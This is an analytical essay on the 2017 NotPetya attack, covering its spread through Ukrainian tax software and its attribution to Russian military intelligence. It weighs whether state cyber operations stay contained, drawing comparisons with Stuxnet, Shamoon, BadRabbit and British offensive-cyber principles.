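# NotPetya and the claim that harm from state cyber operations stays contained

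## The attack of June 2017

NotPetya is malware, software written to damage or take over other people's computers. On 27 June 2017 it spread out of Ukraine and disabled the networks of companies, hospitals and public bodies in dozens of countries. The White House has called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history." The attack came in the fourth year of the conflict that began when Russia annexed Crimea. The United States and the United Kingdom hold the Russian military responsible, and U.S. prosecutors have charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denies involvement.

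People who study state hacking often return to NotPetya because it bears on the claim that harm from state cyber operations stays contained. That claim can mean several things, and the events of June 2017 show how those meanings differ.

### A tax program and its updates

The malware reached its first victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine use to send tax information to the government. About a million businesses used it, roughly 80% of those in the country, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers reportedly got into Intellect Service, the local firm that makes the program, with an employee's stolen password and a server that nobody had updated in four years. They then altered the updates it sent to customers. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches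 many victims at once by tampering with software or a service they already trust.

The most detailed technical account of the tampering is ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), which the Slovak security company published a week after the attack. ESET found a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider into a machine, in three M.E.Doc updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Each time the program checked for a new update, the backdoor collected email usernames and passwords, along with the EDRPOU number, an identifier unique to each organisation that does business in Ukraine. It sent these to M.E.Doc's own update server inside an ordinary request, so a network administrator would have seen no traffic to an unfamiliar address. It could also run whatever the operators sent back. ESET pointed out that the EDRPOU number let the operators identify the organisation using each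 infected copy.

The attackers seem to have used the channel once before June. On 18 May, three days after the second altered update, they pushed out ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It infected few machines. ESET hypothesized that Intellect Service had released a clean update on 17 May that the attackers did not expect, and that most customers had already installed it.

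The fullest source on the day of the main attack is the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020). On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, the operators rerouted traffic bound for the M.E.Doc update server to a server they controlled in France. They did this from 12:14 to 3:31 p.m. Moscow time, and computers that checked for an update during that period received NotPetya. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017), written during the outbreak, is consistent with this account. It reports that the company's monitoring detected the M.E.Doc updater launching the malware at about 10:30 GMT, or 1:30 p.m. in Moscow.

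Three hours was enough because NotPetya was a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. It searched the network for other computers and installed itself on them using stolen passwords and two flaws in Windows. It then encrypted files of dozens of common types, cleared logs that an investigator would use, and restarted each machine after a random delay of ten minutes to an hour.

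### The ransom note

Victims saw a demand for $300 in bitcoin per computer and a false guarantee that they could recover their files "safely and easily." The note told them to send proof of payment to a single email address. Fortune (2017) reported that the email provider quickly suspended that account, which left payers with nobody to write to.

Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* gives a better reason to think that the ransom was never the point than the dead mailbox does, since the mailbox might only mean that some criminals had planned badly. In working ransomware of this type, including the older Petya that NotPetya imitated, the screen shows an "installation ID" from which the attacker can extract the victim's key. Kaspersky's analysts traced how NotPetya produced its ID and found that it was random data containing no key, so even an operator who wanted to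 honour a payment could not have used it to unlock the disk. Kaspersky therefore classed NotPetya as a wiper, malware that destroys data permanently and sometimes poses as ransomware.

Whether individual files could be recovered is somewhat less clear. Microsoft found that the malware saved the key for the files on each drive, locked with a second key that the attackers held, much as real ransomware does. ESET accordingly wrote only that the attackers had made decryption "very unlikely." U.S. prosecutors went further, calling the ransom a ruse and alleging that the operators could not have restored the files of anyone who paid. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose assessment Wired-GOV republished as *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), also found that victims had no means of recovering encrypted data.

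### How far it went

The usual figure of 65 countries comes from Microsoft. It saw the first infections in Ukraine, where more than 12,500 machines encountered the malware, and then infections in another 64 countries, including Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Russia and the United States. The figure counts countries where Microsoft's software detected the malware, and gives little indication of how badly anyone there suffered.

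The machine totals from the same monitoring are less reliable. Within days, Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide, over 70% of them in Ukraine. But Maersk and Merck alone later reported losing or having to reinstall about 75,000 PCs. Microsoft evidently detected only a fraction of the infections, and Ukraine's share of the total may differ from its share of those detected.

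Inside Ukraine, the malware struck banks, newspapers, electricity companies, government agencies and the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl. It also spread to Russia. Steinberg and colleagues list the oil company Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom among the victims there.

### Maersk, Merck and Heritage Valley

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, managed 76 ports and about 800 vessels in 2017, close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. NotPetya entered its network through M.E.Doc, which Maersk had on a computer in Odessa for its Ukrainian tax returns. Its IT executives had warned about outdated systems and a global network with too few internal barriers. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out.

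The malware paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Crane operators could not load or unload ships, lorry drivers queued for hours, and refrigerated containers needed emergency power to keep their contents from spoiling. The company lost its booking system, and after some days its staff resorted to paper records, WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts. Disconnecting the global network took about two hours, and by then most of it was already damaged.

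Up to 600 people at a time then worked on the rebuild from an emergency centre in Britain. They found backups for most individual servers, but none for the domain controllers, which map a network and control who may use what on it. Maersk had set up its roughly 150 domain controllers to restore one another, but they all failed together except one, in an office that a power cut had taken offline. Steinberg and colleagues place that office in Ghana. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

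Adam Banks, who had to rebuild Maersk's Windows systems, and Andy Powell, the company's security chief, place the power cut in a different city, Lagos, Nigeria. Banks does so in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025), and Powell in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPetya Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. The Columbia study relied largely on press reports, so Lagos may well be right. In both versions, a company that moved nearly a fifth of the world's sea freight was able to restart because of a local blackout. Its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months, and the company put its costs at $250 million to $300 million.

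Merck, the American drug maker, was exposed in the same way, through a server in its Ukrainian office that ran M.E.Doc. Insurance Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the attack hit more than 30,000 laptops and desktops and 7,500 servers. It disrupted sales, manufacturing and research, and one researcher told a colleague that she had lost fifteen years of work. A plant near Philadelphia that supplies vaccines to the U.S. market stopped working, and a temporary employee at a nearby office recalled two weeks in which "there was nothing being done."

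Merck could not meet that year's demand for Gardasil 9, the leading vaccine against the virus that can cause cervical cancer. It borrowed 1.8 million doses, the entire U.S. emergency supply, from the Pediatric National Stockpile and took eighteen months to replace them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention maintains that the loan did not affect the stockpile's ability to deliver medicine.

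Heritage Valley Health System was a much smaller and less likely victim. It runs two hospitals, 60 physicians' offices and 18 community facilities in western Pennsylvania. According to the indictment, the malware entered its network at 7:23 a.m. local time through a connection to another organisation that NotPetya had already infected. That was a little over two hours after the operators began delivering it to M.E.Doc users.

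The worm used Heritage Valley staff credentials to spread between machines. Over the next few hours, clinicians lost patient lists, medical histories, examination files and earlier laboratory results, and had to repeat laboratory work needed before operations. The cardiology, nuclear medicine, radiology and surgery systems were unavailable for about a week, and other administrative systems for almost a month. The group spent more than $2 million on recovery, far less than Merck did, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), which announced the charges, described the outage as a threat to public health and safety.

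### Who did it

Suspicion fell on Russia at once. ESET attributed the attack to a group it called TeleBots, which it had already tied to other supply-chain attacks on Ukraine, and Ukraine's security service blamed Moscow. Western governments did not attribute the attack to Russia until February 2018. On 15 February, in the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, Lord Ahmad attributed it to the Russian government, specifically its military, citing an NCSC assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible." The White House followed within hours, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* reported, and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate." The Australian Government (2018) joined them the next day. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, a later list of Russian operations,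 named the GRU.

On 15 October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers had been tracking as TeleBots or Sandworm. The European Union had sanctioned the same unit that July, according to CERT-EU (2020), the EU institutions' computer emergency team. The indictment covers NotPetya, the blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and the sabotage of the 2018 Winter Olympics. All six defendants face every count, but prosecutors accuse only Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin of writing parts of NotPetya. They also allege that Andrienko, Pliskin and others celebrated after the malware was released. The Justice Department stressed that the charges are "merely accusations" and that the defendants are presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise.

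The Kremlin "categorically" rejected the 2018 statements (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*). Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called them part of a "Russophobic campaign" that was not based on evidence. Russia also pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers.

The public evidence is much stronger on how the attack worked than on who ordered it. ESET and Microsoft reconstructed the M.E.Doc route from the code in 2017, and the prosecutors' account three years later matches theirs, including the collection of EDRPOU numbers, except for a one-day difference over the last altered update. On who ordered the attack, readers mostly have to trust governments, because any decisive proof is probably in classified assessments, as Insurance Journal's reporters noted. The governments' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Australia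 reached its view partly by consulting the other two. Still, the case for the GRU's responsibility is good, and Moscow's denial contains no other explanation. The infection of Russian companies does not rule out Russian responsibility if the operators could not control where the worm spread.

### What "contained" could mean

That possibility is where the dispute over containment begins. Spillover is harm from a cyber operation to people or organisations other than its target, whether or not the operator foresaw it. The containment claim, that harm from state cyber operations stays contained, comes in three versions:

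1. The on-target version: effects stay on the target.
2. The intended-effects version: effects are the ones the operator intended, wherever they land.
3. The small-harm version: some harm does reach people beyond the target, but it is small.

NotPetya challenges each version of the claim differently. Whether it contradicts the on-target version depends partly on who the target was. The British government named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the primary targets, which makes the harm to Maersk and Merck spillover. Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia also meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case the operators would have seen Maersk's Odessa office as a legitimate target. A hospital group in Pennsylvania was outside the target on either account.

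The intended-effects version could hold despite the harm to Heritage Valley if the operators had wanted damage on that scale. Prosecutors allege less than that, saying that officers pressed ahead "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties." Accepting a consequence is different from intending it, and it is hard to see why the GRU would have wanted to hit Rosneft. Under the small-harm version, spillover happened but was small. Testing that requires adding up the losses and deciding what to compare them with.

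## The case that state cyber operations stay within bounds

People who hold the containment claim mostly based it on operations other than NotPetya. They think the public learned to fear malware from the wrong examples, such as Blaster, a worm of the early 2000s that disrupted railway signalling at the American company CSX and check-in at Air Canada, although nobody seems to have intended either. A government that attacks another usually wants a particular result from a particular victim, and they think this keeps the damage narrow.

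Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, American specialists in computer security and policy, developed the technical side of the argument. The security researcher Dave Aitel criticised a draft of their paper in July 2016, a year before NotPetya, in *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). They examined the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz and Sony Pictures, and judged that none had done significant damage beyond its intended target. James Acton, in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, likens the best malware to guided bombs and missiles, which cause much less collateral damage than unguided ones. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, concluded from the attack on Natanz that turning code into a weapon is hard, and that attackers therefore have less of an advantage over defenders than most people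 assume. The British government has adopted a version of the view as policy for its own hackers.

Their arguments fit together as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious damage requires detailed knowledge of one particular target.
2. Malware can check where it is and do nothing anywhere else.
3. Intelligence services depend on secrecy, and widespread damage ends it.
4. States fear that an operation will rebound on them or provoke retaliation.
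5. Therefore most state operations are narrow.

One widespread attack like NotPetya does not refute a conclusion about most state cyber operations. A fairer test is whether the premises hold for operations meant to destroy and for operators who care little about harming bystanders.

### What an attacker has to know

Breaking machinery from a distance takes a lot of preparation. The standard example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Acton, like most writers on the subject, believes that the United States and Israel were behind it. The attackers had to know which controllers ran the centrifuges, how the plant's engineers had set them up and what speeds a rotor could survive. *Stuxnet Dossier*, the security company Symantec's analysis of the code, estimates that they needed the plant's design documents, a replica of its equipment and five to ten core developers for perhaps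 six months, besides testers and managers. Acton adds that they reportedly tested the code on real centrifuges of nearly the same type.

More generally, a successful cyberattack usually requires more intelligence than an attack with bombs or missiles, according to the National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*.

Acton thinks that this need for knowledge also protects bystanders, because malware often fails when attackers know too little about the target. In 1999 American planners had the right street address for a Yugoslav government supply office, matched it to the wrong building and destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Malware built on a similar mistake might well have done nothing. He does not claim that this always happens. In 2008 the United States attacked a terrorist website in Saudi Arabia without understanding the system that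 hosted it, and reportedly disrupted more than 300 other servers.

The premise is much weaker for operations that only destroy data. Bellovin, Landau and Lin thought such operations mattered less. They reasoned that well-run organisations keep backups, and that Sony and the South Korean banks that North Korea had apparently attacked all recovered without much delay. But Maersk had backups and still faced a long rebuild after NotPetya. The operators did not need to know anything about the company to cause this. They needed only a tax program that it used and a worm that worked on ordinary Windows networks.

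NotPetya's operators did not need to know their victims for the attack to work, but without that knowledge they could hardly have foreseen its effects. According to the National Academies' comparison, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones. Bellovin, Landau and Lin give the example of an attacker who studies only a foreign ministry and disables its mail server, not knowing that the health ministry relies on the same machine.

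### How Stuxnet recognised its target

Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery, governed the centrifuges at Natanz. Engineers load a controller's program from a Windows computer. Stuxnet infected Windows computers, looked for one that ran the Siemens software for this job, and examined any controller connected to it. Symantec found that the code repeated its examination every fifteen minutes and went ahead only if three things were true:

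- The controller was one particular Siemens model, the 315-2.
- Its configuration included a particular module for communicating over Profibus, an industrial network.
- Its configuration listed at least 33 frequency converters of two makes, one from Fararo Paya of Tehran and the other from Vacon of Finland.

Water systems, gas pipelines and many other facilities use frequency converters to set the speed of electric motors, but very few would have had that many from those two companies on that model of controller. Stuxnet did not alter controllers at facilities without that setup.

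Even on a matching controller, the code first recorded the converters' output for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, then waited another two hours. It then drove them at 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it slowed them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes before returning them to 1,064 hertz. According to a calculation reproduced in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, at 1,410 hertz the rotor wall of the centrifuge type used at Natanz would move at 443 metres per second, about the limit of what its aluminium could withstand. Stuxnet concealed the altered program from anyone who inspected the controller, so the plant's staff saw centrifuges failing for no visible reason.

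A state wrote a worm whose destructive part would run in perhaps one facility in the world, which is very good evidence for the target-checking premise.

### Limits on spread and limits on effect

That examination did not limit where the worm itself could spread. The controllers at Natanz had no connection to the Internet, so the attackers reportedly infected Iranian contractors and relied on their staff to carry the code inside on USB drives. To improve the odds, they designed Stuxnet to copy itself through removable drives, two Windows flaws that worked across a local network, shared folders, database servers and the project files that engineers pass to one another. They did add some restraints. An infected USB drive wiped its copy of the worm after infecting three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

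Stuxnet spread beyond Iran despite its restraints. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, with connections from more than 155 countries. The company could reconstruct part of the route because each copy of Stuxnet recorded the machines it had passed through. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. Those 12,000 machines belonged to 1,800 network domains, and Symantec attributed this spread to the five organisations' dealings with partners.

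Bellovin, Landau and Lin read Stuxnet's limit on spreading by USB as a sign of care, since a worm that spread too fast would have drawn attention. Symantec called the method of spreading "promiscuous" and suggested that the attackers had accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the plant. The history of the code favours Symantec's reading. An earlier version, described in Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, could spread only through engineers' project files, and the attackers later loosened that limit by adding the other routes.

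Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of U.S. Cyber Command, wrote a chapter with Michael Sulmeyer and Ben Buchanan in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), edited by Perkovich and Levite, that distinguishes between stopping code from spreading beyond its target and stopping it from doing harm where it arrives. Stuxnet spread beyond its target but did little harm to the other machines it reached. Its designers could accept that spread because they had limited its effects so strictly.

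Shamoon, the malware with which Iran apparently attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, was the reverse. It spread only through shared drives inside the company's network, and it erased the disks of the computers it infected. The damage to Aramco was severe but stayed within the company. The attackers at Sony needed no automatic limit because they spent months inside the network choosing which systems to break into and planning the destruction. An operation can be contained by limiting either how far it spreads or what it damages. NotPetya had neither limit, since it spread from one organisation's network to another's and destroyed data on the computers it infected.

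Stuxnet also caused some minor harm beyond Natanz. Bellovin, Landau and Lin note that the standard advice after any intrusion is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything, because nobody can be sure what the intruder left behind. Even an inert infection therefore makes work for its owner. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network, and Schmidle, Sulmeyer and Buchanan cite reports that the safeguards did not prevent every ill effect. Strictly, then, the on-target version of the containment claim fails even for Stuxnet, while the small-harm version holds easily. The intended-effects version holds nearly as well if "effects" means broken centrifuges and excludes the cleanup.

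It is unclear how far this generalises, because target-checking is something a careful operator can do and other operators may leave out. Acton makes the same point about malware in general, that people can use it with discrimination but need not. Schmidle and his co-authors, who had more reason than most to defend American practice, call the idea of low collateral damage "as much aspirational as operational." They also note that a check like Stuxnet's needs detailed information about the target, which takes time and probably earlier intrusions to collect. An operator in a hurry will be tempted to leave the check out.

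### Secrecy and the fear of consequences

Stuxnet's attackers had a selfish reason to avoid damage elsewhere. Breaking one batch of centrifuges would not have set Iran's programme back much, so the attackers had to repeat the sabotage over many months, which they could do only while the plant's staff blamed something else. Wrecked computers in Indonesia or the United States would have brought investigators. The New York Times reported that Stuxnet was exposed because it spread too widely, though other accounts dispute this. If the report is right, the attackers lost the operation because they limited its spread too loosely.

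Secrecy matters even more to spies. In 2020 the operators behind the SolarWinds compromise tampered with updates to widely used network-management software, much as NotPetya's operators had done with M.E.Doc, but broke further into only some of the organisations they could reach. Being selective helps spies who want to read correspondence for months without being noticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Responsible Cyber Operations* nevertheless lists SolarWinds alongside NotPetya among incidents with widespread impact.

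Lindsay has come to see Stuxnet the same way. A Hertie School announcement of a talk he gave describes it as one part of two decades of discreet campaigns, whereas most earlier studies had treated it as a single act of cyber warfare. That fits the containment view, since such campaigns have to be discreet to continue.

Most state hacking probably is of this quiet sort, which is a problem for the conclusion. Aitel's first complaint about Bellovin, Landau and Lin was that they put spying tools and attack tools under one definition of "cyber weapon". Counting the many quiet thefts together with the few destructive attacks makes the total look reassuring, but mainly because thieves do not want to cause damage. An operator who wants visible damage has no secret to protect after the first hour. NotPetya's operators had had hidden access to a large share of Ukrainian businesses since April 2017,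 and they gave it up in one afternoon by launching the attack.

Fear of the consequences could also, in principle, restrain an operator who does not mind being noticed. Bellovin, Landau and Lin give an example from 1940, when German bombers aiming for London's docks hit the centre of the city by mistake. The Royal Air Force then attacked Berlin, where it also hit homes, and Hitler launched the Blitz, apparently in revenge. They add a risk specific to code, that its victims can study and reuse it. A few researchers at private companies analysed Stuxnet in their spare time. Somebody later used several of Stuxnet's techniques in IRONGATE, malware for industrial systems, and leaked documents describe a CIA programme for reusing other people's malware.

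An attacker can make reuse harder by using a small program that opens the way in and then deletes itself, or by encrypting the damaging part with a key that exists only on the target's machines, as the makers of the spyware Gauss did. After an operation, it can tell software makers about the flaws it used. Aitel thought historical evidence did not support the paper's conclusions about preventing this kind of spread.

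States do seem to weigh such things. President Obama reportedly reviewed the operation against Natanz repeatedly over a large diagram of the plant, with generals, intelligence officers and lawyers in the room. Lindsay's finding that cyber operations appeal most when deterrence is intact also suggests that states like them as a form of pressure that will not start a war.

But fear of consequences restrains a state only if it expects to face them. Acton observes that governments can deny a cyberattack more plausibly than an air strike, so collateral damage does less harm to their reputation. He allows that the opposite could happen, and that others might hold countries able to build precise malware to a higher standard. His first point fits NotPetya better, since its operators disguised it as crime and Moscow still denies responsibility.

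A narrow operation may still provoke a broader reply. Bellovin, Landau and Lin describe Shamoon as Iran's apparent retaliation for Stuxnet. If so, the most carefully targeted attack on record led to the destruction of computers at a company in Saudi Arabia, a country that nobody has accused of taking part in Stuxnet. Stuxnet still meets their test for containment because the test covers only a weapon's own effects, not any retaliation by the victim.

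### The law, and the British principles

The U.S. Defense Department's Law of War Manual prohibits "inherently indiscriminate" weapons, those that cannot be used in a way that both distinguishes military from civilian targets and keeps civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. The rule excludes few weapons, because almost any weapon can meet both conditions where only enemy forces are present. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of each new weapon before adopting it.

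Bellovin, Landau and Lin translated the test into two conditions for malware. The attacker must be able to direct it at designated targets, and it must minimise significant harm to everyone else. Because the second condition covers only significant harm, their position is closer to the version of the containment claim in which harm beyond the target is small than to the version in which there is none.

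The second condition can be harder to meet than it looks. Suppose that an attacker wants to cripple an air-defence unit by disabling a server on which both the unit and a civilian organisation depend. The law requires that the civilian harm not be out of proportion to the advantage gained, but the attacker cannot judge this without knowing that the civilian organisation is there. Neil Rowe (2017), in *Challenges of Civilian Distinction in Cyberwarfare*, discusses how an attack on an apparently military target can hit civilians by accident, and adds that civilian systems are easier to attack.

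Bellovin, Landau and Lin consider how hospitals could, in theory, identify themselves by publishing their Internet addresses or putting a machine-readable tag on their computers. They note that an army could put the same tag on its own machines, and that checking for a tag could expose the malware. One might add that a tag protects a hospital only from operators who check for it.

Exactly how the law of war applies to cyber operations is also not well settled, according to the manual's own chapter, US DoD's *Cyber Operations* (2015). And that law governs armed conflict, whereas much state hacking happens in peacetime.

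Britain has tried to close part of this gap with its own public standard. The National Cyber Force, which the government created in 2020 from staff of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, carries out the country's offensive hacking. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits the force to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. "Accountable" means legal under domestic and international law and consistent with national values. "Precise" means carefully timed and targeted, based on a deep understanding of the environment. "Calibrated" means that planners assess an operation's impact, including the risk of escalation, and keep that assessment up to date.

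Some procedures support the three words. Planners survey the target's systems before and during an operation, and each plan passes several approvals in which its benefits are weighed against its risks. Ministers answer for the force's work, a commissioner reviews its use of surveillance powers, and a parliamentary committee oversees it. The document also requires tools that behave predictably and that operators can control.

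Much of this writes the containment view into procedure, and it reflects a real preference. The force says it often gains more by making an adversary's systems unreliable over time than by shutting them down, because an adversary can quickly replace a dead system but may go on distrusting a faulty one. An organisation with this preference has little use for a worm that destroys every system it infects, although the document still allows for destructive operations.

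Still, this is the force's account of itself. As a rule it neither confirms nor claims its operations, so outsiders cannot check one against the principles, and it admits that measuring the effect of covert work is often very hard. To save time, the force prefers "blocks of capability" that it can use against many targets with as little tailoring as possible, and it avoids investing heavily in single-purpose tools unless they are critical. This fits poorly with the premise about detailed knowledge. The force maintains that operations built this way are still precise. If so, the precision comes from the planning and approvals around the tool, and another service could use much the same tool without them.

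### NotPetya as the exception

The Record reported that when the National Cyber Force published its principles, Britain contrasted them with "reckless" attacks by Russia and China, with NotPetya as the leading example. The UK government drew the same contrast in its own announcement. On this reading, NotPetya shows how one service behaved when it ignored the rules, and is weak evidence of how states behave in general.

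This argument has considerable merit. None of its four premises rules out wide damage, and an operator who skips the target check, does not care about secrecy and expects to deny everything has removed the restraints. Proponents can therefore explain NotPetya without abandoning any part of the argument.

The explanation works less well as a statement about the GRU. U.S. prosecutors accuse the unit that released NotPetya of also attacking Ukraine's electricity supply in December 2015. Bellovin, Landau and Lin describe that attack as well planned, and the three affected distributors recovered within hours. So the unit could also run a narrow operation against a chosen set of companies. Its recklessness with NotPetya looks like a choice it made for one operation. That is less reassuring than a defect of one service would be, because other services could make the same choice. NotPetya was also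 not the only worm to spread around the world in 2017. The Infosecurity Magazine article also names WannaCry, which had done so weeks earlier.

It is hard to establish how exceptional such attacks are. Acton concedes that many publicly known cyberattacks had imprecise effects and harmed unknown numbers of bystanders, but adds that the public record is probably misleading because discriminating attacks are easier to hide. He is likely right, which would mean that hidden operations are narrower on average than known ones. But an argument about operations nobody has seen cannot be checked, and it would sound just as plausible if the hidden record were worse.

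Even if most operations are narrow, that could be a poor guide to harm. If a service runs a hundred quiet intrusions and one attack like NotPetya, 99% of its operations stay within bounds, but the one attack causes nearly all of the damage.

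## The case that speed and scale cost operators control

If a few operations do most of the harm, it matters what sets them apart. Britain says they are reckless. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), an article by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer in the journal *International Security*, argues instead that operators who want a large effect soon tend to lose control of what they start, and that those who take more care must either work more slowly or accept a smaller effect. The article is mainly about why cyber operations disappoint the governments that order them, and it discusses spillover as one of the ways they do.

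### Working inside someone else's system

Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of subversion, which he defines as exploiting weaknesses to get secretly into a system of rules and practices, then using that system to harm an adversary. Traditionally, this meant planting people inside an institution and using them against it. Computers also run on rules, written as code, and hackers look for flaws in them much as spies look for weak points in an office. In both cases the victim's own system does the damage, so subversion takes fewer resources than an attack by force and is easier to deny.

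The operator depends on a system that other people designed and can take back. An operator has to find a weakness, exploit it and gain control without being noticed, then keep control until the operation takes effect. A victim who notices before then can delete the malware and fix the flaw. Even an operator who goes unnoticed understands only the parts of the system they have studied, and the rest may react in ways nobody planned.

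All this work limits three things, which Maschmeyer defines and measures as follows:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects. He counts the months from when the hackers began developing it until it concluded.
- Intensity combines scope, meaning how severe the effect is on each target, with scale, meaning how many targets it reaches. For scope he uses a ranking of 38 kinds of covert operation by the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson. For scale he counts affected devices and people.
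- Control is the operator's hold over the target system and over the effects produced through it. He looks at whether the victim discovered the intrusion early, whether the effect failed, how quickly the victim undid it, and whether there was collateral damage.

Lennart Maschmeyer argues that operators face a "subversive trilemma" in which a gain in speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two. An operator in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. A bigger effect requires access to more systems, which takes longer to get and gives more victims a chance to notice. Keeping tight control takes extra preparation and usually means hitting fewer targets. An operator can maximise at most two of the three, and raising two together doubles the loss in the third.

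Malware that spreads by itself makes the problem worse because it can reach many machines the operator knows nothing about. Maschmeyer's example is the Morris Worm of 1988, a supposedly harmless network-mapping tool that disrupted much of the early Internet. His example of a slow operation is Stuxnet, which took five years to develop. He allows for exceptions, "unicorn" operations whose hackers are unusually skilled and lucky, so the trilemma describes a tendency.

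### Five operations in Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the trilemma on five disruptive operations against Ukraine, all of which he links to Russian military intelligence. He drew on forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with 23 people during a visit in 2018. He chose Ukraine because he thought the trilemma was least likely to appear there. The attackers were skilled and tolerant of risk, knew the language and much of the equipment, and had years to practise.

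| Operation | Preparation | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Low scale, high scope | Partial effect, undone within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | High scale, high scope | Early discovery; effect undone within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | High scale, highest scope | Early discovery; partial effect, undone within 75 minutes |
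| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Highest scale, medium scope | Early discovery; lasting data loss, collateral damage and unintended consequences |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low scale, low scope | No early discovery; effect produced, spread controlled |

The hackers prepared the election attack in a hurry because Ukraine had called the vote unexpectedly in March 2014. The article's table gives three months of preparation, but its text gives two. On 21 May, four days before the vote, the hackers disabled computers at the Central Elections Commission. They had overlooked the backups, which staff used to restore the system in time.

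The first attack on the power grid began in May 2014, when hackers emailed malware to energy companies. They needed five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 they cut power to 230,000 people, and the companies restored it by switching to manual control. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success more to luck than to stealth, because all the companies had noticed the intruders months earlier and done nothing.

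A year later the same group, Sandworm, blacked out part of Kyiv with malware that could in theory also have damaged the machinery. The attempt to cause damage failed because of a small mistake by the hackers, who entered the wrong network addresses because they had missed that the control equipment reversed them when it carried out commands.

NotPetya took six months to develop, counting from a related worm that the group released in December 2016. Its makers adapted existing ransomware. An anonymous expert told Maschmeyer that it disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine, an estimate based on the companies he had helped to recover. Of the five operations Maschmeyer examines, it was the only one that measurably hurt Ukraine's economy and the only one for which he records collateral damage. Maschmeyer believes that the operators could not predict or control the worm after releasing it, and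 that its scale was an accident that led to sanctions and indictments Russia had not expected.

### BadRabbit

The comparison with BadRabbit, NotPetya's successor, matters most because the same group seems to have tried to fix what had gone wrong with NotPetya. On 24 October 2017, visitors to several legitimate websites, mostly news sites, saw a pop-up offering an update to Adobe's Flash Player. Anyone who ran the file installed BadRabbit, which encrypted the computer and demanded a ransom. Before the pop-up appeared, a script on each site sent details of the visitor's browser to the attackers' server. According to ESET's research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2017), the server could use those details to identify visitors of interest. The server that distributed the file was online for about six hours.

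Most of Bad Rabbit's code came from NotPetya. Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group, concluded with high confidence that the two shared a core codebase, but had only low confidence that they had the same authors. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BadRabbit Actors Planned Attacks Since 2016* put the overlap at 67%.

BadRabbit's operators, unlike NotPetya's, could have restored the disks of people who paid. Kaspersky's *Bad Rabbit ransomware* (2017) describes how its analysts extracted the password that the malware had generated on a test machine and unlocked the machine by entering it at the locked screen. The ID shown to victims contained what the attackers needed to recover that password with their own key, which NotPetya's ID did not.

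Kaspersky counted almost 200 targets in Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and Germany. The Kyiv metro lost its card payment system, according to the security company Digital Guardian, and staff at Odessa airport had to enter passenger data by hand, which delayed several flights.

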